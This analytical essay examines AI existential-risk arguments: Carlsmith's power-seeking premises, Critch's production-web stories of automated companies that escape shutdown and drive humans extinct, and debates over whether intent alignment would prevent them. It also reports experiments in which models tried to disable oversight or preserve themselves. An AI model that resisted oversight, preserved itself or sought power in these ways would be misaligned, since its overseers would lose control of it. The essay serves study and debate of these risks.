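# AI catastrophe without a misaligned agent: structural and multipolar accounts of existential risk

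## The power-seeking argument and the idea of a research programme

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most arguments for taking this possibility seriously depend on AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. A smaller group of writers does not rely on that premise and traces the risk to competition between firms, deterrence between states, or institutions that no longer need people. The issue between the two groups is whether AI could still end human control of the future if every system did what its operator wanted.

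The answer affects where safety work should go. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe alignment research as the leading AI companies' main contribution to making advanced AI safe. As a first approximation, they take alignment to mean that an AI system tries to do what its designers or users want. If AI with the wrong goals is the whole problem, successful alignment research solves it. Otherwise, people could still lose control of the future even if that research succeeds completely.

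### What the terms mean

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, loosely follows Ord and defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction is the clearest case. Humanity surviving but permanently losing any say in what happens may be another, but that needs further argument, since an optimist could hold that AI systems left in charge would make something good of the future. Carlsmith is worried about people losing power without choosing to, and he grants that a deliberate decision to share power with AI systems might turn out to be right.

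A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend, so not every AI system that does harm is misaligned. Carlsmith gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudged a share price. The system had the right goal but pursued it badly. Misaligned behaviour comes from a fault in the objectives themselves, and it may be entirely competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, and compares mistakes like the trading system's to an employee giving a bad presentation.

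An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the term this sense in 2018. It is also called "single-single" or "one-to-one" alignment, because it concerns one system and one operator. As Carlsmith reads Christiano, the system must have something like a hypothesis about what the operator wants, and act on it. It is not enough that the two happen to want the same thing, say as many apples as possible. An intent-aligned system can still misunderstand the operator's wishes or fail to carry them out, and those wishes may be bad for other people.

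Because of that last gap, one quick answer to the opening question is that an operator might want to rule the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that fully obedient AI able to dominate humanity would give whoever controls it an unparalleled concentration of power, and that it is hard to think of anyone who could be trusted with it. This is a serious danger that needs no misaligned AI. But the explanation is still an agent with a bad goal, though a human one, and in such a world some people keep control of the future. The harder version of the question assumes that the AI systems are obedient and that no operator is trying to cause the catastrophe.

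### Carlsmith's six premises

Explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe without a misaligned agent requires a clear account of how it could do so with one. Carlsmith's is among the most explicit. It covers the period up to 2070, a date he chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to see the claims confirmed or refuted, but the reasoning does not depend on that date. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones.

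1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
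3. Systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some of the deployed systems meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This power-seeking grows, taken together, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
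6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Premises 3 and 4 introduce the misaligned agent, and the production web, gradual disempowerment and the other structural cases try to do without them. Premise 5 also depends on them, because it concerns the growth of the power-seeking in premise 4. An argument that drops premises 3 and 4 therefore needs another account of how humans lose power.

Both premises rest on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that power will usually help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are. Carlsmith illustrates the thesis with a system that runs an electricity grid and has faulty objectives, so that in certain storms it supplies town A and leaves town B dark. The system is misaligned, and people may die in town B, but it does not threaten humanity's whole future. The danger would be different if the system broke into other computers to plan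 its supply to town A, or resisted engineers who came to take it off the grid. Carlsmith thinks that a planner with faulty objectives and a good model of the world will tend towards such power-seeking by default, but he treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. He points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders learned to seize movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, though their reward did not mention blocks or ramps. The experiment was small and artificial, and Carlsmith notes that nobody was trying to train the tendency out.

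The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) attacks this support in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims that writers tend to conflate. The first is that power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue power. The strongest, which Carlsmith's argument requires, is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he has other values that count against it. He argues that a case for catastrophe must show that AI agents will be so indifferent to the consequences that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuing power. He finds that neither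 the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this.

Part of his case is a test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. He asked it whether, if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living human tumours to speed up the trials. It refused, for the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model that recognises a monstrous plan when a philosopher describes it shows little about what a more capable system would do on a long task when nobody asks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the other side. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, for which more power is always useful. They also cite experiments from 2024 in which leading models tried to disable oversight or acted to preserve themselves, though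 they admit it is unclear how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it computes.

Premises 3 and 4 are disputed, which is one reason to care whether catastrophe could happen without them. An account that does not use them would still hold if Thorstad turned out to be right, or if engineers learned to build advanced AI that reliably does as its operators intend. Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who described the production web, holds that the central problem is many people delegating to many AI systems at once. Carlsmith disagrees in a footnote. He says he would feel substantially better about the situation if single-single alignment were solved, but does not argue the point there.

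### Several actors do not make a structural cause

The terms "multipolar" and "structural" are often used together but mean different things. "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors or AI systems, none of them dominant. "Structural" describes an explanation that locates the cause of catastrophe in incentives and relations among actors rather than in the goals of any one of them. A scenario with many AI systems can therefore still depend on a misaligned agent.

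Older discussions often pictured a single AI system taking over the world. Carlsmith explicitly treats this as one version of a broader danger, that humans permanently lose power, whether to one system or to many. Many misaligned systems of similar ability, competing and bargaining with one another, would be enough to cause this. He compares the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. This scenario is fully multipolar, and it still relies on every premise of the power-seeking argument.

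Carlsmith also uses competition earlier in his argument, to explain why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Firms and governments that race each other may cut back on safety to keep their position, which puts pressure on their rivals to do the same. The developer who takes the risk gets the profit, while most of the harm from a failure falls on everyone else, and any single deployment may add only a little to the total. Carlsmith compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, but notes that other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, have strong rivalry without a collapse in safety, so the outcome is not automatic. This reasoning is structural, but he uses it to explain how misaligned agents come to be deployed, and the agents then do the damage.

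The climate comparison can be extended beyond Carlsmith's use of it to show what a purely structural cause would look like. No power station has a goal its owner did not intend. Each supplies the electricity its owner wanted, and the planet warms. On a strictly structural account of AI catastrophe, AI systems without unintended goals could cause harm in the same way, and that harm could end human control altogether.

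Existing classifications of AI risk only partly follow the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey chapter, sorts risks by cause into misuse, where humans use AI to do harm; misalignment; and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems. The systemic category is close to "structural", but it also includes the concentration of power in a few hands, which may happen simply because somebody wants it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category called polarity, which distinguishes single-agent risks from those that arise when several agents interact and the harm cannot be traced to any one of them. Carlsmith's crowd of misaligned systems would count as multi-agent because no single system is to blame, even though misaligned agents cause the whole disaster. Classifying a risk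 by the number of agents therefore leaves open what, if anything, is wrong with them.

A structural cause can still lead to a catastrophe that involves a misaligned agent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI far more intelligent than people. A rival may win. The race may set off a war, because it encourages the automation of nuclear decisions and leaves both sides unsure of the balance of power. Or humanity may lose control of the AI. International relations scholars know defeat and war from earlier arms races, and neither requires an AI system with goals of its own. In loss of control, as the paper describes it, a superintelligence escapes and takes charge. The same rivalry lies behind all three dangers, so calling an account "structural"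 because it begins with a race doesn't answer the opening question.

### Lakatos on research programmes

Even if some accounts do without premises 3 and 4, they share the label "existential risk from AI" with the argument they depart from, and often the same authors, readers and funders. They could belong to the same enterprise as that argument or to a separate one under the same name. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian refugee who became professor of logic at the London School of Economics, developed a vocabulary for this kind of question, which concerns how theories are connected over time.

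On a simple reading of Karl Popper, a theory that conflicts with observation is refuted and must be abandoned. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that this rule would force scientists to abandon every theory at once, since every theory conflicts with some observations from the start. He proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory.

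The theories in a research programme share a hard core of claims that researchers have decided to keep even when evidence goes against them. The core usually implies nothing observable by itself, so it needs a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions to connect it with observations. When a prediction fails, researchers change the belt. The programme's negative heuristic is the rule not to blame the core, and its positive heuristic is a rough plan of what to work on next and how to modify the belt.

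The discovery of Neptune illustrates each part of Lakatos's scheme. Lakatos himself taught the scheme with an invented planet that strays from its orbit, but astronomers went through nearly the same steps with a real one. By the 1840s they knew that Uranus was not following its calculated path. They had calculated that path from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, which were the hard core (C), and from a belt of assumptions (B₁) about the masses, positions and number of the bodies in the solar system. It followed logically that C and B₁ could not both be right, but not which of them to change.

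Most astronomers kept C, as the negative heuristic prescribes. The positive heuristic was to respond to a disturbed orbit by searching for another body whose gravity was disturbing it. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge independently replaced B₁ with a new belt, B₂, which contained one more planet, and used the errors in Uranus's predicted path to calculate where that planet should be. At the Berlin Observatory in September 1846, Johann Galle searched the region Le Verrier had specified and found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted place.

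On Lakatos's terms this change was progressive, because B₂ predicted a planet in a definite part of the sky, which B₁ had not, and the prediction proved true. Lakatos requires every step of a programme to add empirical content like this, but he requires confirmation only now and then, so researchers can persist when some predictions fail. A programme is degenerating when its changes accommodate facts that conflict with the theory but predict nothing new, or when its new predictions keep failing. If astronomers had declared that Newton's laws hold for all planets except Uranus, they would have removed the contradiction without predicting anything new.

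The same method failed with Mercury, whose orbit also drifts in a way that Newton's theory did not account for. Le Verrier proposed unseen matter closer to the Sun, but observers who looked for a planet there found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016, revised June 2026) uses Mercury as a key case. The anomaly remained unexplained for decades, and Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. A sound positive heuristic tells people what to try but does not guarantee that it will work.

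That heuristic also sets the order of work. In Lakatos's account, Newton began with one point-like planet orbiting a fixed, point-like sun. He then let both move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave them size, made them spin, and let them pull on each other. He knew that each early version was false, and he made hardly any of the early changes in response to an observation. This ordering of work may be the most useful part of Lakatos's scheme for comparing arguments about AI, because people can agree about the danger and still have quite different ideas of what to work on next.

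Lakatos applied his idea outside physics, which suggests that it may also apply to arguments about a catastrophe that has not happened. He judged Marxism a degenerating programme because its bold early predictions failed and its defenders explained each failure after the event. He even applied the idea to Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic, which made no predictions about observations. The sign of decline there was that Carnap's programme had come to solve mostly problems it had created itself. A later amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar also helps, because it lets a fact that everybody already knows count as a new prediction if nobody designed the core to explain it. Mercury's drift counts for Einstein in this way.

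Verdicts that a programme is progressing or degenerating should be tentative, though. In 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, his student Peter Urbach argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of very large gains between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos himself wrote that "one must treat budding programmes leniently". Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, thought this leniency left the scheme with no content. If scientists had to abandon degenerating programmes, they would give up some that were about to recover, and if they didn't have to, the scheme would be hard to distinguish from having no rules. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes,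 not advising scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the problem as unsolved. The dilemma matters less when the aim is to describe what a body of work holds fixed and what it sets out to do, and so whether two bodies of work differ in their core or only in their belt.

### Three questions for each case

The production web, a war between automated deterrents and the gradual loss of human influence look very different. Asking the same three questions about each lets us compare them, with the answers from Carlsmith's argument as the baseline.

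Carlsmith applies "misaligned" to the objectives of particular AI systems. A structural account might apply it to a market, an arms race or a state instead, which raises the question of whether the word still means anything definite, since a market has no designer whose intentions it could depart from.

Carlsmith's argument does not lead to catastrophe if all AI systems are intent-aligned. The power-seeking in his fourth premise is unintended and comes from faulty objectives. Systems that were really trying to do what their operators wanted might make mistakes or serve bad people, but they would not seek power in his sense, so the argument would stop at that premise. The assumption of intent alignment has to cover every system and last over time. If it covers only today's AI, a misaligned agent can enter the story later without anyone having argued for it.

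Carlsmith discusses preventing catastrophe from power-seeking AI by controlling systems' objectives, limiting their capabilities, and managing the circumstances they meet. He also thinks an adequate response would probably have to address one or more of the problem's underlying causes: the technical difficulty of alignment, the incentives to deploy systems before anyone has solved it, and the number of actors able to take that risk.

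## Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) presents stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. Similarly, power stations that each serve their owner can together warm the planet. Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the post with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert.

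### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The stories rest on what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), a process involving many agents that tends to run its course regardless of which agent carries out which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the people choosing the way at the front can swap places with those following at the back, and the group still gets there.

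A process can have either property without the other. A tour is robust if the guide fetches every straggler, but it depends on a particular person, because it ends if the guide goes home. A line of people passing buckets to a fire doesn't depend on who stands where, but it fails if one of them walks off. Critch is interested in processes with both properties, which continue when a participant is removed or replaced.

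Critch points out that persuading the whole group to choose another restaurant may be easier than keeping one person from going. He suspects that the same is true of some routes to AI catastrophe, where aligning or shutting down a particular system or company would not be enough and might even be harder than changing the structure around it. He advises against treating a RAAP as an agent in its own right. He also does not think all RAAPs are harmful, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among regulators as one that could protect society.

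### The story

In Critch's first version, labelled 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants". The software analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing even the chief executive, and companies that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind.

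Highly automated companies also negotiate faster, and over time they form a small economy of their own. In Critch's story, it includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of precision manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. These companies can supply one another with everything they need to keep operating, and Critch calls this closed network the production web. One of the companies develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the companies in the web, who leave with generous retirement packages.

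Up to this point few people have reason to object, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are still serving people or only appeasing them. The courts don't help, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too necessary for daily life to shut down. The companies no longer need human goodwill, so less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans die out.

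### What changes between versions

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The first product is a coding assistant, and some companies use it to write their own negotiation software. A company in the web later builds the management assistant that came first in 1a. From then on the two stories are the same.

In version 1c, human institutions are more capable. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the flow of transactions, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax these rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either relax their own rules or lose significance. People appeal to their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find they could do so only through a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends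 on them.

Version 1d is much faster. A fictional company, CoinMart, releases free software for automated bargaining to promote its new digital currency. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are programs that broker deals and take a cut through self-executing contracts. Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some of them run anonymous news sites that leak true information to weaken companies' bargaining positions. One DAO builds free homes, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and many existing homeowners receive cars, yachts or new houses so that they will not call for regulation. Early in the second year, a DAO gets every nuclear power to disarm, in some cases by sending armed drones to their leaders. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth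 with factories that build more factories.

All four versions move toward more automation and less human control, and all end in extinction. Critch argues that if readers find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because the background market forces seem realistic. This is a fair account of why readers find the stories persuasive, but it is weak evidence that the outcome is robust, because Critch chose which details to change and gave every version the same ending. The variants illustrate a process that does not depend on who does what, but the argument that a real economy would behave this way has to come from the mechanism behind them.

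### Competitive pressure as a control loop

That mechanism is a control loop, which corrects a system when it strays, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. Companies that produce faster and more cheaply grow while slower ones shrink, and human workers and managers are among the slower parts. Critch later retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023). In their version, some companies insist on idealistic grounds that human workers must remain integral to their operations. Fully automated competitors undercut them, and eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed. In version 1c, the same pressure acts on whole countries.

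This is why Critch expects little from fixing one company at a time. If a regulator closed the most dangerous firm, its customers would go to the next most automated one. Knowing the loop also allows rough forecasts. For instance, one can expect machines to take over managing money without knowing whether banks will automate themselves or lose their business to something else.

This argument shows that one careful company cannot halt the process, because less careful rivals take its place. But if every company's AI were aligned, there would be no less careful rivals, so the argument does not show that the process would continue. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman raised a version of this objection, which remains the main point of dispute about the production web.

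The loop may also be weaker than it is in the stories. One reviewer, who has everyone they mentor study the 2021 post, objected to its assumption that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient option. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automated ones. Critch himself cites policy research that found precedents for both races to the top and races to the bottom on safety standards. Such friction would slow the loop but not change its direction unless companies also gained something by keeping people involved.

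The closest thing to a real precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, which was small by comparison. As Critch and Russell describe it, stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Nobody in particular was responsible, and people were able to reverse the damage. The crash shows that interactions between automated systems can cause harm on this scale. It is much weaker evidence that an economy could close itself off from people over several years.

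### Two explanations of the same catastrophe

Critch gives two explanations for what would have happened if one of the stories came true. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that first took control away from humans and then drove them extinct. Critch says the two explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are.

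Someone who accepts the agent-focused explanation would try to give all the agents strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans, while someone who accepts the agent-agnostic one would try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He admits that someone still has to work out what level of competition is tolerable in a given industry.

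The agent-focused remedy requires more than intent alignment. An intent-aligned management system would protect humanity only as far as its company's board wanted that and was willing to pay for it. A system that gave weight to human survival regardless of what its operators asked for would be safer in this story, but less obedient.

Critch and Russell make the agent-agnostic remedy more concrete. They argue that governments will eventually need to regulate algorithms as they now regulate food and drugs, and suggest that heavy use of computing power could trigger oversight. Auditing companies one at a time would not be enough, because the danger may lie in a pattern that no company is responsible for or can even notice. They therefore want one or more institutions to monitor the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and assess whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it.

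### Earlier versions of the idea

Critch did not present the idea as new, and he mentions two pieces by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses the name of an ancient god for whatever perpetuates a system that everyone hates, instead of blaming a culprit. In 2016 Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values, which is already most of the production web. Critch says he wanted to add emphasis on what keeps such a process running and on how little it matters which agent carries out each step.

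The third forerunner is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report by Critch and the AI researcher David Krueger (2020). It describes autonomous corporations that people set up with good intentions, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more efficient, and that later spread to mining, oil drilling and forestry. If these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would have nothing left to trade and so no influence over what they did. Humans would then survive only if the leading corporations gave them something like social assistance and environmental protection for reasons other than people's economic output.

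Critch and Krueger also explain why an economy like this would probably kill people, which is covered only briefly in the production web story. Humans need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, whereas machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Most of the ways an unstoppable industrial system could change the Earth would therefore kill humans, even as a side effect.

They also give a reason to think about many systems at once. Once a single person can safely delegate to a single powerful AI system, its makers have an incentive to sell copies, rivals have an incentive to imitate it, and outsiders want a share of control. On this view, success with one-to-one alignment could quickly produce a situation nobody has studied, with many owners and many systems.

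### Whether the misaligned agent has gone

The production web is meant to be a catastrophe that no single agent causes, but Critch's wording makes it doubtful that he has removed the misaligned agent. He loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production, but adds that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers trained to yield productive business practices in the early days of the management software. Humans eventually find that these are "objectives misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". They are also misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, since nobody in the story intended production to continue after the customers were dead.

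Blaming the company instead of its AI systems, as a defender could, changes little. On that view, each system does what the company requires, and the company pursues output at everyone else's expense, as companies run by humans sometimes do. But a fully automated company has no managers or staff who could make it act differently from its software, and Critch identifies its true objectives with the software's parameters. Unlike a market, a company also has owners, so it makes sense to ask whether it is doing what they intended. Here it plainly is not, since they die with everyone else.

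The worry about "appeasing" also suggests that the companies are misaligned agents. They benefit people less once they no longer need to keep them happy, and an agent that treats people well only while it depends on them is a standard example of a misaligned one. The companies most resemble misaligned agents in version 1d, where the DAOs acquire computing power, plant news stories and threaten heads of state. Carlsmith would count all of this as power-seeking, and few people would suppose that the developers intended it. Competition helps explain why so many systems with these goals exist and why nobody stops them, but the systems are still misaligned agents.

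Part of the difficulty is that Critch had earlier used "misaligned" in another sense. Critch and Krueger call an AI system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment, and they count any collection of automated decision-making units as one system, even if the units compete. By that definition, a machine economy that uses up the oxygen is misaligned because of the outcome, whether or not any machine in it had the wrong goal. This does not fully resolve the difficulty in the 2021 stories, though, because there Critch applies the word to the companies' objectives.

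The 2023 version comes closer to removing the misaligned agent from the story. Critch and Russell describe the companies' objectives as a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by emulating human business leaders. The software's goals are therefore roughly those of the people it replaced. Their summary of the story does not mention faulty AI goals. In it, the technology spreads because it helps its users, and competition leads people to hand over control. Humanity cannot agree on when to slow down, and once the loop has closed the companies have no commercial incentive to protect people. The ending is also less certain, since humans may manage a shutdown, though with decades of deprivation. But Critch and Russell keep the line about misaligned objectives and the worry about appeasement, so readers can still interpret the story as one about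 misaligned AI. To rule that out, they would have to show how AI systems that keep trying to do what their boards want could continue after the boards want them to stop.

### Extinction by industrial dehumanisation

Critch restated the argument in October 2024 in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, an essay about why he had founded a healthcare company, and called the danger extinction by industrial dehumanisation. He gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and dies out as a result. He gives a further 50% chance that humanity keeps control at first, gradually cedes the Earth to AGI, and then dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of these. He places 40 percentage points of that second risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying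 between 2040 and 2050.

In the online discussion of the essay, Critch confirmed that the two figures do not overlap, so the total is 85%. The 50 points come out of the 65 that remain after early loss of control, so he puts the chance of extinction at about three in four if humanity survives the arrival of AGI. These are personal forecasts that he does not derive from a model.

The essay also explains the catastrophe differently. Nobody wanted it in the 2021 account, but Critch now expects it because 1% to 10% of humans will gradually and willingly tolerate the replacement of humanity by machines, and will gain power as this happens. He calls this attitude successionism. It includes shortsightedness and selfishness, which would fit the earlier stories, but also a wish to punish humanity and a belief that AI systems are its rightful children. He grants that the AI may well be aligned, in the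 sense of obeying successionist creators or users, and concludes that technical work on obedience does not address the problem.

This account removes the misaligned AI more completely than any of the production web stories did, partly by adding people who accept the outcome. That makes it less structural and closer to misuse. The evidence about these people is also thin. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. Developers may not resemble the wider public, and telling a colleague that humanity deserves to be replaced is very different from working towards it. One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder problem would be getting them to agree that it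 was coming.

Critch distinguishes a machine economy, which includes mining, construction, utilities and freight, from a human economy of industries that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He therefore wants the human industries to grow rich enough from AI to defend human interests politically, as other industries lobby for theirs. A reader asked how humans could sustain that influence without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they could not, and that to avoid extinction humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines. He sees healthcare as a place to start because its final customers are still people.

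## Whether obedient AI would stop the production web

Critch published the production web stories on 31 March 2021, and commenters soon asked how companies could end up killing their own shareholders if their AI systems were trying to do what their boards wanted. Paul Christiano, who had defined intent alignment, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, pressed the question hardest. Both thought that good one-to-one alignment would prevent most of what Critch described.

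### Where an aligned firm would turn on its owners

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories fail their own users and owners, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense. Critch asked her to point to a single decision that showed this, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might have made it. Christiano instead asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned chief executive makes as its company stops benefiting people.

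Christiano argued that an aligned firm would look much like the firms in the stories. It would automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as any rival, because that would earn the most for its owners. Competition therefore explains why the companies produce so much, but not what happens to the proceeds, which an aligned firm would use as its owners wished. If a system came to value production for its own sake, someone must have failed to align it. Christiano applied the same reasoning to the ending, in which the machines still get their factories and electricity. If their owners were running out of food and oxygen, aligned machines would put the same effort into securing those.

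Critch replied with an account of how a board might lose control of its company by giving orders. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they cannot reach an agreement, and Critch named antitrust law as one obstacle. Although the system has followed its instructions throughout, the company has drifted away from what anyone wanted.

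Critch thought this was possible because alignment comes in degrees. A system that is very nearly aligned may be safe for one decision but unsafe over a great many, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano accepted the idea of degrees, but he thought a system that keeps its owner content with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. He said people would get such a system if they made no progress on alignment and deployed the machine learning systems of the day.

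Critch's example could describe two different systems. One works fast because the board told it to, and makes mistakes that a meeting would have caught. It is intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, which allows for errors. The other knows that its actions will kill the board and continues because nobody is checking. It is not aligned under any reasonable definition. Critch's account begins with the first system, but it is hard to explain how that leads to extinction without the second, unless the automated executives all fail to foresee it or the boards overrule them when they do.

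Other commenters thought that aligned executives would do more than warn, and that several of them, reasoning independently, could explain the problem to their boards, propose a plan for slowing down and start negotiating it with other companies. Kosoy added that people could ask an aligned AI system that was bad at cooperating to design one that was good at it. Christiano and Critch agreed that alignment does not automatically make a system a successful bargainer. Critch believed that people need to do the research on bargaining in advance, while Christiano thought they could leave much of it to aligned systems.

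### How much human values cost a competitor

Critch also made a more general argument that does not depend on boards and meetings. Entities that use their resources only to acquire more tend to outcompete entities that want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Anything spent on people is not reinvested, so over time the holdings of owners who spend on people should shrink to nothing.

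Christiano agreed with the direction of this effect but disputed its size. In his example, owners on average save 99% of what they have, while one group saves only 95% because it spends more on human welfare. He said that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of the world will have fallen by about half.

A simple model gives roughly his figure. Growth of 10,000-fold is about 13.3 doublings. If the group's share shrinks once per doubling, by the ratio of its savings rate to the average, the fraction it keeps is

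(0.95 / 0.99)^13.3 ≈ 0.58

The group has lost 42% of its share, but it is about 5,800 times richer than when it started because the economy is so much larger. It would keep 28% of its original share with a savings rate of 90%, and about 6% with a rate of 80%. To keep only 1%, it would need a savings rate near 70%, which means spending 30% of its wealth in every doubling while everyone else spent 1%.

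The model assumes that both savings rates stay constant, that everyone earns the same return, and that nobody taxes or seizes anything. It also assumes that the gap applies only once per doubling. If it applied ten times per doubling, because growth was slow compared with spending, the group would keep only about 0.4% of its share. If the rates were instead fractions of income, and each owner's wealth grew continuously in proportion to what they saved, the group would keep about 69%. Christiano thought that people could stay safe and keep their present quality of life while consuming very little, and would need to do so only for a limited period of growth.

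Christiano noted that taxes and war could easily outweigh this effect, since taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers and war expropriates even more. He thought competition was more likely to do harm through a war between blocs with different savings rates, or through a race into space with insecure property rights. The important question would then be what treaties people, or aligned machines acting for them, would negotiate. Critch's variants of the production web differ mainly in which jobs are automated first, which matters little to this argument.

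Critch's worry holds up best against the assumption that careful and careless owners earn equal returns. He agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but thought that ignoring human values would bring a substantial advantage early on. If keeping people in charge halved the growth rate of the group's wealth, then by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group would be only 100 times richer and would hold 1% of its original share, however little it consumed. Christiano answered that the main cost of this kind is getting AI systems to do what their owners want, and that alignment research is the easiest way to reduce it. If an aligned system can work at full speed without supervision, its owners give up almost nothing. Critch thought that coordination would add a high cost of its own. Neither of them measured these costs, and the savings calculation can't settle the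 disagreement because it assumes equal returns.

### What governments would do with honest advice

Shulman first objects that few actors would need to agree. In 2021 he put annual output at more than $20 trillion for the United States, more than $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan combined, and more than $14 trillion for China, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

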